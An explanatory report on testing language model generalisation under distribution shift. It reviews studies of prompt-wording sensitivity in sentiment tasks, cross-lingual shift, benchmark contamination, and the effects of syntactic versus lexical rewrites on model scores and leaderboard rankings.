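# Cross-lingual and Syntactic Distribution Shift as a Test of Language Model Generalisation

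## Distribution shift in pretrained language models

A language model is a computer program that predicts how a text continues, using statistical regularities learned from a large body of other text. Generalisation is its ability to do well on text that differs from what it learned from. Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train or adapt a model and the data used to test it. Researchers create such differences on purpose to study generalisation. For example, they may change a sentence's grammatical form or translate it, then check whether the model still answers questions about it correctly.

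For decades, the standard test contained no deliberate distribution shift. Researchers split one collection of examples at random, trained on one part and tested on the other. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022) describes how models had matched or passed human scores on many such tests by 2019, while a run of studies showed high-scoring models failing on data collected or built in other ways. Natural language inference, for example, is the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. The people who wrote the contradicting sentences often simply added "not" or "never", so a model could learn to answer "contradiction" whenever a negation appeared. The negation is a surface cue, a feature of form that predicts the answer in the training data without determining it. A random split reproduces this pattern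 in the test data, so the shortcut still works there.

### Pretraining, fine-tuning and prompting

In pretraining, developers train a model only to predict missing or upcoming words in an enormous, mostly unsorted corpus. Fine-tuning continues the training on a much smaller set of examples of a particular task, such as film reviews labelled "positive" or "negative". It changes the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Chat models usually go through several rounds of fine-tuning, on sample conversations and on ratings of their answers.

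In few-shot prompting, the user writes a few solved examples into the prompt, adds a new question in the same format, and lets the model continue the text. The model's parameters do not change. Zero-shot prompting includes no solved examples.

### What shifts

Write x for an input, such as a sentence with a question about it, and y for the answer. A data set has a joint distribution over the two, which factors as

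p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y|x)

Here p(x) is how often each input occurs, and p(y|x) is the probability of each answer given the input, which in effect describes the task. A distribution shift exists whenever p(x, y) differs between training and test data.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes, but the task stays the same because p(y|x), the distribution of outputs given an input, is fixed. For example, a model trained on questions about active sentences faces covariate shift when it is tested on questions about passive ones. If p(y|x) changes, the same input can call for a different output. Hupkes and colleagues give the example of "it doesn't run", which is a complaint in a software review and a compliment in a mascara review. Both distributions can also change at once.

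Terminology for distribution shift is unsettled. Hupkes and colleagues call a change in p(y|x) "label shift" and note that others call it "concept shift". The thesis *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) uses "label shift" only for a change in how common each answer is, with p(x|y) fixed. Naming the factor that changes, such as p(y|x), is safer than relying on these terms.

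A change in p(y|x) is a poor test of generalisation because the model's training does not determine which answer it should give. Researchers who test models on rewritten or translated inputs therefore try to change only p(x). Whether they succeed depends partly on how they define y. For example, if the correct answer to a question is "yes" in English and "ja" in German, translating the question also changes the answer, unless the scorer maps both words to one label.

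A new language poses a deeper difficulty. If all the training examples of a task are in English, p(x) is zero in the training data for every German sentence, so the data don't determine p(y|x) for German. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, prove that when test inputs fall outside the region that training inputs cover, the usual measure of change in p(y|x) is arbitrary and no sample can estimate it. A standard correction for covariate shift also fails, because it weights each training example by the ratio of its test probability to its training probability, and with an all-German test every English example gets a weight of zero.

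Chen and Xia address this by comparing neighbouring inputs instead of identical ones. Their method pairs training inputs with test inputs so that the total distance between partners is small, then averages the difference in answers over the pairs. They tried it on enzyme data and images, but not on language. A parallel test set, whose items are translations of one another, is similar, except that a translator supplies the pairs. The assumption that p(y|x) is fixed then becomes the assumption that both members of a pair should have the same answer, which depends on the quality of the translation.

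### Which data count as unseen

Researchers call test data "out of distribution" when it differs in this way from the training data. The label is easy to justify for a small model. In *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026), researchers trained a model from scratch on TinyStories, a corpus of machine-written children's stories that should contain no spelling mistakes, and then added typos to a chosen share of the words in the test stories. The typos were almost certainly new to the model, and the researchers could control the size of the shift.

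Nobody has that control over a large commercial model. Its developers may not disclose the corpus, and a disclosed corpus can be too big to search properly. *LMD3* (2024) avoids this problem by counting a text as in distribution only if it comes directly from the training corpus. This definition is explicit, but it makes a sentence that differs from a training sentence by one comma out of distribution, just like a sentence in an unknown language.

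Near-copies of test items are common enough in training data to matter. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the public training corpus of Olmo 3 for "semantic duplicates", training items that pose or solve the same problem as a test item in different words. They searched all of the later training data but only 1% of the pretraining data, and still found duplicates for 76% of the problems in CodeForces and all of those in MBPP, two sets of programming problems. No single standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicate pairs. This evidence comes from programming rather than syntax, but the problem is probably worse with translations. A German version of an English test item shares hardly any word sequences with it, so a filter that matches strings would miss it.

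Another workaround is to test only on text published after the model's training cutoff. *LUNA* (2023) notes that such tests go out of date as developers release new models. The workaround is also weak for testing grammar, because a news story from last week may report new facts, but its passives are of a kind that any large web corpus contains.

Anna Rogers, who studies the evaluation of language models, argued in a keynote at the 2023 GenBench workshop on generalisation that nobody had yet established any ability in these models that goes beyond their training data, and that the field lacked the methods to do so. Her argument applies most strongly to claims about all of a model's training data. A narrower claim, that a test differs from the fine-tuning data or from the examples in the prompt, is often easy to check. Researchers therefore have to state whether they measure the shift against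 all the training data, the fine-tuning data or the prompt.

When a model fine-tuned on English questions is tested on German ones, German is new relative to the fine-tuning data but not to the pretraining data. *From Form(s) to Meaning* (Ohmer, Bruni and Hupkes, 2024) puts German at 5.8% of Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages, and English at 46%. Good German answers would therefore show that the skill carried over to a language the model already handled, which is a real finding but a smaller one than success in an unfamiliar language. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) lists a change of language among severe shifts, under which performance can drop abruptly. That description fits a model pretrained on a monolingual corpus much better than one pretrained on a multilingual corpus.

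A drop in the score also needs careful interpretation. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) points out that it may reflect the test data's distance from the training and pretraining data combined, rather than the intended distance from the fine-tuning set.

### The GenBench taxonomy

Hupkes and colleagues proposed the GenBench taxonomy, which classifies generalisation experiments by their motivation, the type of generalisation they test, the kind of shift, the source of the shifted data, and the locus of the shift. The locus is the stages of training and testing between which the shift occurs.

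Three of its six types of generalisation are relevant to rewritten and translated sentences. Structural tests measure whether a model can handle grammatical forms it didn't see in training, typically by removing a construction from the training data and then testing on it. Cross-lingual tests mostly fine-tune a multilingual pretrained model on labelled examples in one language, usually English, and test it in others. Robustness tests check whether a model has learned the task itself or a surface cue that happened to accompany the right answers, like the negations in the inference data.

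The locus of a shift can lie between training and test data, between fine-tuning data and fine-tuning test data, between pretraining and later training, between pretraining and test data, or in several of these places at once. The English-to-German example has a shift within fine-tuning. The scheme places few-shot prompting between pretraining and test data because it does not count examples in the prompt as training data. For this report, however, a shift within the prompt deserves its own category. If a prompt contains three solved English examples and a German question, the experimenter fully controls the shift, even when the pretraining corpus is secret. A change in the wording of the instruction around an unchanged sentence, which a small sentiment study examined with the early language model GPT-2, also deserves its own place.

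Hupkes and colleagues applied the scheme to 619 experiments in 449 papers. Structural and cross-lingual generalisation were the least studied of the six types, while tests across domains, such as from news to fiction, made up more than 30%. These results describe the field in 2022 and are slightly skewed, because the reviewers searched for papers with some form of "generalise" in the title or abstract, and they acknowledged that cross-lingual researchers often write "transfer" instead. A more lasting finding is that a growing share of papers claimed to test generalisation without examining how the test data related to the training data. The reviewers labelled these shifts "assumed" and suspected that ever larger, often private corpora were the main cause.

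### One sentence in six versions

The table uses six versions of the simple sentence "The actor praised the director" to show what a model must handle in rewriting and translation tests. For each version, it gives the correct answer to the question "Did the actor praise the director?" The last two columns give the answers that two crude shortcuts would produce. The first shortcut picks the first person mentioned as the one who did the praising. The second ignores word order and answers "yes" whenever an actor, a director and a word for praising all appear, in either language.

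| Version | Change | Correct | First person praised | Words only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The actor praised the director | none | yes | yes | yes |
| The director was praised by the actor | passive | yes | **no** | yes |
| The actor commended the director | synonym | yes | yes | yes |
| The director praised the actor | roles swapped | no | no | **yes** |
| Der Schauspieler lobte den Regisseur | German | yes | yes | yes |
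| Den Regisseur lobte der Schauspieler | German, director first | yes | **no** | yes |

(Bold marks a wrong answer.)

The last sentence keeps the original meaning because German marks the roles on the article. "Den" shows that the director received the praise, and "der" shows that the actor gave it, whichever comes first. The new order only shifts the emphasis a little, as the English passive does.

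A model that understands the sentence must give the same answer when only the form changes, as in the passive, the synonym version and both German sentences. It must also change its answer when the meaning changes, as in the role swap, which contains exactly the same words as the original. The first requirement exposes the first-person rule, which passes the role swap but fails on the passive and the reordered German. The second exposes the words-only rule, which gives the same answer for all five versions that share a meaning and fails only on the role swap.

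Trained models are sometimes perfectly stable without having learned anything useful. *Accurate, yet inconsistent?* (2021) describes a small model, fine-tuned to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing, that labelled every pair in the test "equivalent".

### Accuracy and consistency

Accuracy is the share of answers that are correct. Consistency is the share of items on which a model gives the same answer to two versions of the same question, whether or not that answer is right. Suppose a model answers ten yes-or-no questions, first about the original sentences and then about rewrites that keep the meaning:

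| Items | Original | Rewrite | Same answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | right | right | yes |
| 6–7 | right | wrong | no |
| 8–9 | wrong | right | no |
| 10 | wrong | wrong | yes |

Seven of the ten answers are right in each round, so accuracy is 70% both times and alone would show no effect of rewriting. But four answers changed, two from right to wrong and two from wrong to right, so consistency is only 60%.

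Accuracy and consistency do constrain each other. Ohmer and colleagues point out that consistency cannot exceed one minus the difference in accuracy, because every point of difference requires a changed answer. When the accuracies are equal, this limit is 100%, so it doesn't restrict consistency. In the ten-item case, two scores of 70% are compatible with any consistency from 40% to 100%. Consistency is 40% if the three errors in one round fall on different items from the three in the other, and 100% if the errors are the same in both rounds.

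Real models show the same cancelling. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on factual and mathematical questions in several wordings, after checking that the paraphrases kept the meaning. In the most striking case, a small Qwen 3 model had exactly the same accuracy on the original wording as by majority vote over all the wordings, but the two verdicts differed on 23% of the questions. Some of these differences may be between wrong answers and unattempted questions, which were graded separately but do not affect accuracy. For GPT-4.1, a much stronger model, the verdicts differed on 9% of the same questions. Newer models may well be more consistent, but an unchanged accuracy score would not show that they are.

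More accurate models are not always more consistent. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports a correlation between accuracy and consistency of 0.79 among larger models and −0.51 among smaller ones. One possible reason for the negative correlation is that a weak model can be very consistent if it habitually gives the same answer.

Some flips are unrelated to the rewrite, because many models choose their words partly at random. Faghih and colleagues switched that randomness off. Ohmer and colleagues kept a little of it and measured its effect by asking GPT-3.5 the same question twice. On questions about Olympic downhill medallists, the two answers agreed 88.9% of the time, compared with 61.5% when the second question was a paraphrase, so the paraphrase did not cause all of the disagreement.

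## Changing the prompt's wording in sentiment experiments

Sentiment classification means deciding whether a text, such as a film review, is favourable or unfavourable. It suits experiments on prompt-phrasing shift, a change in the instruction or template around an unchanged input. The task has only two classes, labelled reviews are plentiful, and an experimenter can word the question in many ways.

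### Three GPT-2 models and three prompt formats

Raja and Vats (2025), in *Evaluating Generalization and Representation Stability in Small LMs*, compared few-shot prompting with fine-tuning on three versions of GPT-2, from smallest to largest: distilgpt2, gpt2 and gpt2-medium. They drew 1,000 film reviews at random from the IMDb collection, using 800 for training and 200 for testing.

To prompt the model, the researchers put a few labelled reviews before each test review and let the model continue the text. A short program then searched the output for a label word, which is a word that names a class.

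| Model | Correct when prompted | Correct when fine-tuned | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| distilgpt2 | 48.5% | 82.0% | 33.5 points |
| gpt2 | 49.5% | 85.5% | 36.0 points |
| gpt2-medium | 53.5% | 87.0% | 33.5 points |

They then varied the format of the prompt:

| Format | Text around the review | Label words |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | "Review: … Sentiment:" | positive, negative |
| Question and answer | "Question: What is the sentiment of this review? … Answer:" | positive, negative |
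| Good/bad | "Review: … Label:" | good, bad |

With prompting, accuracy was about the same in the standard and question formats but dropped sharply in the good/bad format, most of all for gpt2-medium. Raja and Vats also fine-tuned each model on the standard format alone and tested it on all three. Accuracy stayed high throughout, and they concluded that fine-tuning lets models "internalize task semantics beyond surface form". They leave syntactic and cross-lingual shifts to future work.

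The conclusion is justified only if prompting accuracy depended on the format, the fine-tuned models faced the same change as the prompted ones, and a grasp of sentiment is the best explanation for the fine-tuned models' stable scores.

### Prompting scores at chance level

Guessing gets half the answers right when the classes are balanced, as they roughly are here. The standard error of an accuracy p measured on n reviews is

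√(p(1 − p) / n) = √(0.25 / 200) ≈ 0.035

for p = 0.5, or about 3.5 percentage points. All three prompting scores lie within one standard error of 50%. Even gpt2-medium, with 107 correct answers out of 200, did no better than a tossed coin would do about 18% of the time. The advantage of fine-tuning, at least 33 points for every model, is far too large to be sampling error. The differences among the prompted models are not.

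Scores at chance level cannot show robustness, because a model that always answered "positive" would also score about 50% in both the standard and question formats.

They can't show a loss of robustness either, because the models couldn't do the task to begin with. A model that is guessing should stay near 50% even when the format changes. If its accuracy falls well below that, it must either choose the wrong answer more often than the right one or fail to produce a label word that the scoring program recognises. The second seems more likely for models this small, but Raja and Vats do not explain how they counted outputs without a recognisable label. They also give the scores for each format only in a chart, which makes the size of the drop hard to check.

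### A change of label words that may not reach the fine-tuned model

The good/bad format changes both the final cue, from "Sentiment:" to "Label:", and the label words, so either change could have caused the drop. *Mitigating Word Bias in Zero-shot Prompt-based Classifiers* (2023) shows how to separate the two effects. It lists six ways of asking about sentiment and, separately, pairs of label words such as positive/negative, good/bad and great/terrible, so an experimenter can test every question with every pair.

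The change of label words may not have applied to the fine-tuned models. Raja and Vats compute the prediction as the highest-scoring output for a formatted review, and a caption describes the models as "fine-tuned classifiers". Such a classifier usually has one output score for each of the two classes, rather than one for every word in the vocabulary, so it never has to write "good" or "bad". It also needs no solved examples in its input, so those words need not appear there either. If the models worked this way, the new format differed from the standard one by only one word, "Label" instead of "Sentiment", at the end of a review that may be hundreds of words long.

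The fine-tuned models may have generated words. Even then, the comparison would be uneven, because the scoring program counts "positive" and "good" as the same class. A model that had learned to write "positive" could keep writing it in the good/bad format without lowering its score.

Stable accuracy also has a simpler explanation than an understanding of sentiment. A program could ignore word order and count the favourable and unfavourable words in a review, like the words-only rule in the example of the actor and the director. It would do fairly well on film reviews, and none of the three templates would affect it, but it would classify "The sequel is good, not bad" and "The sequel is bad, not good" the same way. Raja and Vats never change the reviews, so their experiment cannot distinguish a model that classifies such sentences correctly from one that counts words.

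Raja and Vats also trained a simple linear classifier on each model's final-layer activations, the numbers that the last layer computes from the text, to identify whether a prompt concerned sentiment, addition or a factual question. Average accuracy was 67% for distilgpt2, 60% for gpt2 and 73% for gpt2-medium. They describe this as a consistent improvement with scale, although gpt2, the middle-sized model, scored lowest. The classifier could also distinguish a film review from a sum without any information about whether the review was favourable.

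### How many reviews the models learned from

Raja and Vats write that they used the same five labelled reviews for prompting and fine-tuning, and their formula for the fine-tuning loss averages over those five. However, their appendix gives the number of examples in a prompt as four. The two numbers may come from separate experiments, but the fine-tuning figure matters more.

The description of the experiment doesn't make clear whether the models were trained on five reviews or on all 800 in the training set. An accuracy of 82% to 87% would be remarkable for models of this size after training on five reviews, but much less surprising after training on 800. It's also hard to see why the experiment would need a training set that large if it used only five reviews. If the models did learn from 800, the accuracy table compares two quantities of data as well as two methods.

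### Fine-tuning in models that write their answers

In *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026) tested whether training on one prompt format carries over to other formats when the model must produce its answer as text. They fine-tuned four Llama and Qwen models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on 48 data sets, then tested them on 11 data sets from tasks absent from the fine-tuning data, using several templates for each data set.

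They scored answers by Rouge-L, which measures word overlap with a reference answer on a scale from 0 to 1. After training with a single template per data set, the smaller Llama model averaged 0.479, but its scores with the best and worst templates differed by 0.419. Training on many templates, with only one template in each batch of examples, raised the model's score with its worst template from 0.210 to 0.363. Across all the methods they tried, a gap of 40–57% remained between the best and worst prompts.

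Word overlap can penalise a correct answer that uses unexpected words, which would exaggerate the gap. However, Sadrieh and Štefánik also measured how accurately the models ranked the candidate answers, and the comparison between methods was mostly the same. A more important difference from the GPT-2 experiment is that their models were tested on new tasks as well as new templates. Their result therefore doesn't refute the stable scores of Raja and Vats, but it makes a general claim about fine-tuning hard to defend.

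The rest of the evidence is mixed. Wei, Shu and colleagues (2025) report in *PAFT* that fine-tuning on a task often makes a model more sensitive to small changes in the prompt, and that drawing a random prompt for each training input counters this. But in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured 50 open models and found that supervised fine-tuning reduces sensitivity, as do larger scale and solved examples in the prompt. The training data may explain part of the disagreement, since fine-tuning on many kinds of instruction exposes a model to far more wordings than fine-tuning on one task.

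Training on a single template can also work well. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) describes 12 models trained with one template to output numbers that follow a stated probability distribution. The researchers then tested the models with prompts that added an irrelevant sentence about the weather, rephrased the request as a question, or put the details in JSON, a structured data format. Every fine-tuned model did better with its worst wording than its untuned counterpart did with its best. This is stronger evidence than the GPT-2 result because the models wrote the numbers themselves, though it comes from a narrow task with no sentences to interpret.

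Most of these comparisons use averages, which can hide changes in individual answers. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) instead proposes "local variance", which measures how much the answer to one example varies across phrasings. In fully fine-tuned models, combining the parameter updates from different templates more carefully during training roughly halved a version of this measure, with little loss of accuracy.

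### Prompts that leave the task unstated

Some apparent sensitivity to wording may come from prompts that don't state the task. *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues, 2026) compared ten "minimal" prompts with ten "instruction" prompts. A minimal prompt gives the review and the beginning of a sentence, such as "All in all, the film was". An instruction prompt asks for the sentiment and lists "negative" and "positive" as the permitted answers.

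The experiments used three LLaMA models, each in a base version and a version fine-tuned to follow instructions. One data set, SST-2, consists of sentences from film reviews. Answers were scored by comparing the probabilities the model assigned to "negative" and "positive" as the next word. The base version of LLaMA-3.1-8B averaged 69.2% with minimal prompts and 85.4% with instruction prompts. The standard deviation across the ten prompts fell from 7.3 to 4.3 points.

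The two label words together received only about 2.5% of the probability on average with minimal prompts, compared with about 53% with instruction prompts. After "All in all, the film was", the next word is more likely to be "great" or "terrible" than "positive", so the score with minimal prompts depended on comparing two unlikely words.

The effect was even larger when Pecher and colleagues searched the model's generated text for a label. Accuracy with minimal prompts was 4.1%, far below the 50% expected from guessing, because most outputs contained no usable label. Instruction prompts, which named the permitted answers, raised accuracy to 72.7%, but results remained unstable, with a standard deviation of 21.3 points.

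The smaller spread in the probability scores may also come from how the prompts end, which Pecher and colleagues do not separate from the effect of the instructions. All ten instruction prompts for SST-2 end with "Sentiment:", while the minimal prompts end with ten different phrases. The words just before the answer probably have a strong effect on the next word, so the instruction prompts may differ less in the words that most affect the answer.

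Instruction prompts made results worse in some cases. The base version of LLaMA-3.2-3B averaged 82.6% on SST-2 with minimal prompts and 77.6% with instruction prompts, and the standard deviation rose from 5.1 to 11.9 points. LLaMA-2-13B also did worse with instructions on SST-2, as did all three base models on AG News, a data set of news items in four topic classes.

Adding solved examples to the prompt had equally uneven effects. Two examples per class raised the instruction-tuned LLaMA-3.1 model's SST-2 score with minimal prompts from 84.8% to 95.1% and reduced its standard deviation from 4.0 to 0.4 points. But the base LLaMA-3.2 model's score fell from 82.6% to 56.6%. Underspecified prompts therefore account for some of the sensitivity, but how much depends on the model and data set.

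To find where the effect arises, Pecher and colleagues trained a linear classifier, called a probe, on the activations of each layer. Probes on the middle layers classified the texts well with either kind of prompt. Accuracy peaked around layer 20 in most cases and then fell towards chance in the last layers. The researchers concluded that the models largely solve the task internally, and that an underspecified prompt mainly disrupts how the final layers turn the solution into an answer.

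A successful probe shows that information about the class is present, but not that the model uses it. The decline in the last layers is also puzzling, because a language model computes its word scores from the last layer in a nearly linear step. If the model can answer 85% of the questions correctly from those activations, a linear probe should in principle do about as well. Some of the decline may come from how the researchers trained the probes.

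### Label words in solved examples

When a prompt contains solved examples, its label words can either support the pattern in the examples or conflict with it. *Text Classification via Large Language Models* (2023) compares several kinds of label word on SST-2:

- the original words, such as "positive" and "negative"
- synonyms, such as "great" and "terrible"
- numbers
- random words
- special symbols without a meaning of their own
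- flipped words, with "positive" standing for a negative review and the reverse

The original label words gave the best accuracy, and swapping them reduced it markedly. A model that learned only from the pairing of reviews with labels would be equally accurate whichever word stood for which class. The drop suggests that the ordinary meanings of the words also influenced the answers.

The pairing still has an effect of its own. *Seeing the Unseen* (2026) compares original, inverted and abstract labels for detecting illicit online promotion. In the two-class version, the model began to rely mainly on the pairing in the examples rather than the meanings of the label words. When the researchers removed the labels, the model wrongly flagged many more harmless texts.

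These results make the good/bad format in the GPT-2 study harder to interpret. Changing "positive" to "good" keeps the meaning for a human reader, but it changes the word the model must produce and that word's associations. Any study that changes label words along with the phrasing measures the effects of both.

### Correct answers in an unexpected form

The scoring method can also add errors. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested seven models with 12 prompt templates on six sets of questions. When they scored answers by comparing the probabilities of the answer options, Gemma-2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, ranged from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another language model judged whether the written answer matched the correct one, the standard deviation was about half a point.

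Hua and colleagues conclude that prompt sensitivity may be more an artefact of evaluation than a flaw in the models. Their evidence is strong for average accuracy but weaker for individual answers. They had people check the models' answers to 50 questions from each set, using all 12 templates. For 73% of the questions, the verdict was the same under every template. On GPQA Diamond, a very hard set of science questions, the figure was 52%. The models ran without random word choice, so the changes in verdict probably came from the templates, apart from any errors by the human checkers.

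### The grammar of the instruction

In an earlier study, *The language of prompting*, Leidinger, van Rooij and Shutova (2023) varied the grammar of the instruction itself, writing 550 prompts that differed in one linguistic property at a time. For sentiment, they took questions such as "Do you find this movie review positive?" and changed the mood, tense, voice or modal verb, or replaced a word with a synonym. The label words were always "yes" and "no", which avoids the confusion in the good/bad format.

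They tested five models without solved examples, using 500 items from each data set. Some small wording changes had large effects on accuracy. OPT 30b, a model with 30 billion parameters, averaged 82.3% accuracy on SST-2 when the question began with "may" and 66.0% when it began with "might". Replacing "review" with "commentary" in the question lowered the model's accuracy from 80.8% to 64.3%.

No grammatical form was reliably best. LLaMA 30b scored higher with active questions than with passive ones on SST-2 (81.9% vs. 78.3%), but lower on IMDb (89.2% vs. 93.0%). OPT-IML 30b, whose instruction tuning included IMDb reviews, scored 89.9% on IMDb with present-tense questions and about 96% with past or future ones. Accuracy did not generally correlate with the prompt's length, the frequency of its words or how predictable its wording was to the model.

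Some of the variants do not mean quite the same thing. "Must you find this movie review positive?" asks about an obligation, and "May you find this movie review positive?" is barely a question. A change of answer is easier to justify between these variants than between the active and passive versions. These models are also several years old, so the sizes of the effects are mainly of historical interest.

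This study puts the question in the passive voice and leaves the review unchanged. A passive prompt such as "Is this movie review found positive?" can have no effect on a model's performance even if the model misreads passive sentences in the review.

### A human baseline

People's answers also depend on how a question is worded, so perfect stability may be too strict a standard for models. Li, Papay and Klinger (2025), in *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*, tested people and five open models with the same changes to the instructions. The human tasks were to rate how offensive a text was and to name the emotion in it. Ten people answered each item under each of ten wordings, and each model answered 100 times.

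The researchers compared the distribution of answers under each new wording with the original distribution, using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. The average was 0.32 for people and 0.22 for the models. This does not show that people are more brittle, because the human samples of ten differ by chance much more than the model samples of 100, and different people answered under different wordings. The variation between wordings is more informative. The divergences had a standard deviation of 0.03 for people and 0.14 for the models, so the models' answers depended much more on which change the researchers made.

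New sets of labels affected both people and models. In the emotion task, for example, a synonymous or reformatted set of labels shifted human answers the most. Typing errors and a reversed order of labels generally affected people less than the models. However, Li and colleagues found statistically significant shifts in human answers for reversed labels in the offensiveness task and for one set of misspelt labels in the emotion task.

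Both tasks require judgement, and answers can reasonably differ between a five-point and a seven-point scale, so it would be unfair to count every such change as a model error. The comparison is less informative about factual questions, where rewording the prompt doesn't change the correct answer.

### What a change of prompt can test

A prompt-phrasing experiment can show how much a model's score depends on one template, and whether training with that template helps the model with others. The experiment needs a model that performs well above chance, label words that stay fixed or vary independently of the phrasing, and a record of the model's answer to each item under each wording. The GPT-2 study does not clearly meet these conditions. Several of the later studies meet some of them, and their results suggest that models are sensitive to phrasing, but less so than rigid scoring implies.

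A model might pass such a test perfectly and still handle language poorly, because the word-counting program would pass too. All these sentiment experiments leave the words, word order and language of the reviews unchanged. Testing whether a model still understands a sentence when its structure changes requires rewriting the sentence itself.

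## Rewriting a sentence's syntax while keeping its meaning

A syntactic rewrite changes a sentence's grammatical structure but is meant to keep its meaning. For example, "The actor praised the director" becomes "The director was praised by the actor". A lexical rewrite instead replaces words with synonyms and keeps the structure.

Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, compared the two kinds on 23 models with roughly 0.3 to 235 billion parameters. They used three sets of questions:

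- MMLU, 15,858 multiple-choice questions on subjects from the humanities to the sciences
- SQuAD, from which they took 1,000 questions about Wikipedia passages, where the answer is a string of words in the passage
- AMEGA, 135 open questions about 20 medical cases, where an automatic evaluator awards up to 50 points per case for following clinical guidelines

### The rewriting pipeline

The syntactic pipeline first splits a text into sentences. A parser, a program that works out the grammatical relations between words, then finds the parts of each main clause. In the example above, it would mark "the actor" as the subject and "the director" as the direct object.

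Next, a set of rules determines which transformations the sentence allows:

| Transformation | Example | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Active to passive | The actor praised the director → The director was praised by the actor | A direct object, a subject other than "it" and a verb other than "have" |
| Extraposition | That the film failed surprised the actor → It surprised the actor that the film failed | A clause as the subject |
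| Wh-movement | The actor praised whom? → Whom did the actor praise? | A question word that is not the subject |
| Dative alternation | The director gave the actor a script → The director gave a script to the actor | A direct and an indirect object |

Each transformation also has a reverse, which makes eight in total. The conditions prevent some obvious mistakes. Without the rule about "have", for example, "The actor has a car" could become "A car is had by the actor".

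If several transformations are possible, the program picks one at random. The language model Llama-3.3-70B receives the sentence, its parts and the chosen transformation, and writes the new version. The new sentence must be grammatical and keep the same content, and the model may change only the main clause.

For the lexical rewrites, the same model replaces words throughout an item with synonyms, under instructions to preserve technical terms and, for SQuAD, the answer string in the passage.

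Each of the 23 models then answers the original and rewritten items, with no solved examples in the prompt and random sampling turned off. The researchers score both sets of answers and compare the scores.

### McNemar's test and Kendall's tau

Kostić and colleagues used McNemar's test to decide whether a model's accuracy differed between the two versions by more than chance. Only questions whose result changed count towards the test. If rewriting had no overall effect, a change from right to wrong would be as likely as a change from wrong to right, like heads and tails with a fair coin. Two invented cases with 200 questions each show how this works:

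| Case | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Net loss | Probability of so uneven a split by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15 | 5 | 10 | 4% |
| B | 55 | 45 | 10 | 37% |

Accuracy falls by five points in both cases, but only case A is good evidence that the rewrites lower accuracy. In case B, the model changes far more answers, and most of the changes cancel out.

The test therefore detects a net loss or gain, so it can miss a very unstable model. With a large set of questions, it can also detect small changes. On MMLU, a 0.9-point drop for Llama-3.2-1B was significant at the 0.001 level.

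Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings agree, from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones. It is the number of pairs in the same order in both rankings minus the number in opposite orders, all divided by the total number of pairs. If four models are ranked A, B, C, D on the original questions and B, A, C, D on the rewritten ones, five of the six pairs keep their order and one reverses, so tau is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

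### Results for 23 models

| Question set and score | Lexical drop | Syntactic drop | Tau, lexical | Tau, syntactic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, accuracy in % | 7.72 | 1.64 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| SQuAD, word overlap with the correct answer (F1) in % | 3.38 | 2.72 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| AMEGA, points out of 50 | 1.25 | 0.54 | 0.89 | 0.87 |

Lexical rewrites lowered the average score more than syntactic ones on all three sets. On MMLU, the lexical drop was significant for 22 of the 23 models. On AMEGA, the lexical drop was significant for only nine models and the syntactic drop for only five. Another five models scored slightly higher after syntactic rewriting, but none of these gains was significant.

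Kostić and colleagues call leaderboards "brittle" because the rankings on SQuAD and AMEGA changed, but the changes were fairly small. With 23 models there are 253 pairs, and a tau of 0.87 means that only about 16 of them reversed. In one of the larger moves, GPT-OSS-120b rose from 14th to 9th on SQuAD after syntactic rewriting, even though its score fell. The score measures how similar a model's answers are in meaning to the correct ones, and GPT-OSS-120b was one of seven models that originally scored within 0.7 points of each other, so small differences were enough to reorder them. The result is a good reason to distrust narrow leads on a leaderboard, but it doesn't show that the rankings are arbitrary.

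### Whether models rely on words more than structure

Kostić and colleagues infer from the larger lexical drops that models depend more on surface word patterns than on an abstract understanding of grammar. The small syntactic drop does not itself support this, because the words-only rule from the actor and director example and a perfect grasp of grammar would both give the right answer after a change to the passive.

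The inference therefore depends on the large lexical drop, and some of that drop probably comes from bad rewrites. In the paper's example, an MMLU question asks which approach expresses Abraham Maslow's idea that some motives matter more for survival than others. The correct option is "Hierarchy of needs", the established name of Maslow's theory. The syntactic rewrite leaves all four options intact, but the lexical rewrite changes the correct one to "Ladder of necessities". It also changes "Expectancy-value", the name of another theory, to "Anticipation-benefit", despite the instruction to preserve technical terms. A psychology student might still choose the right option, but would first have to guess which term each phrase stands for.

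The lexical pipeline can also change much more text than the syntactic one. It can replace words anywhere in the question and the options, while the syntactic pipeline applies a single transformation to a main clause, and only if the clause meets the conditions. Kostić and colleagues don't report what share of sentences the syntactic pipeline changed or whether people checked the results. If many MMLU questions contained no suitable sentence, the average drop from syntactic changes would be small even if models handled the changed sentences badly.

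The SQuAD results suggest that damage to the answers matters. The lexical pipeline had to keep SQuAD's answer strings unchanged, and the lexical drop was only slightly larger than the syntactic one. Four of the five Gemma 3 models lost more F1 to syntactic rewrites. However, SQuAD also differs from MMLU in that the passage contains the answer, so this comparison is not conclusive. A better test would rewrite the MMLU questions and keep their options fixed.

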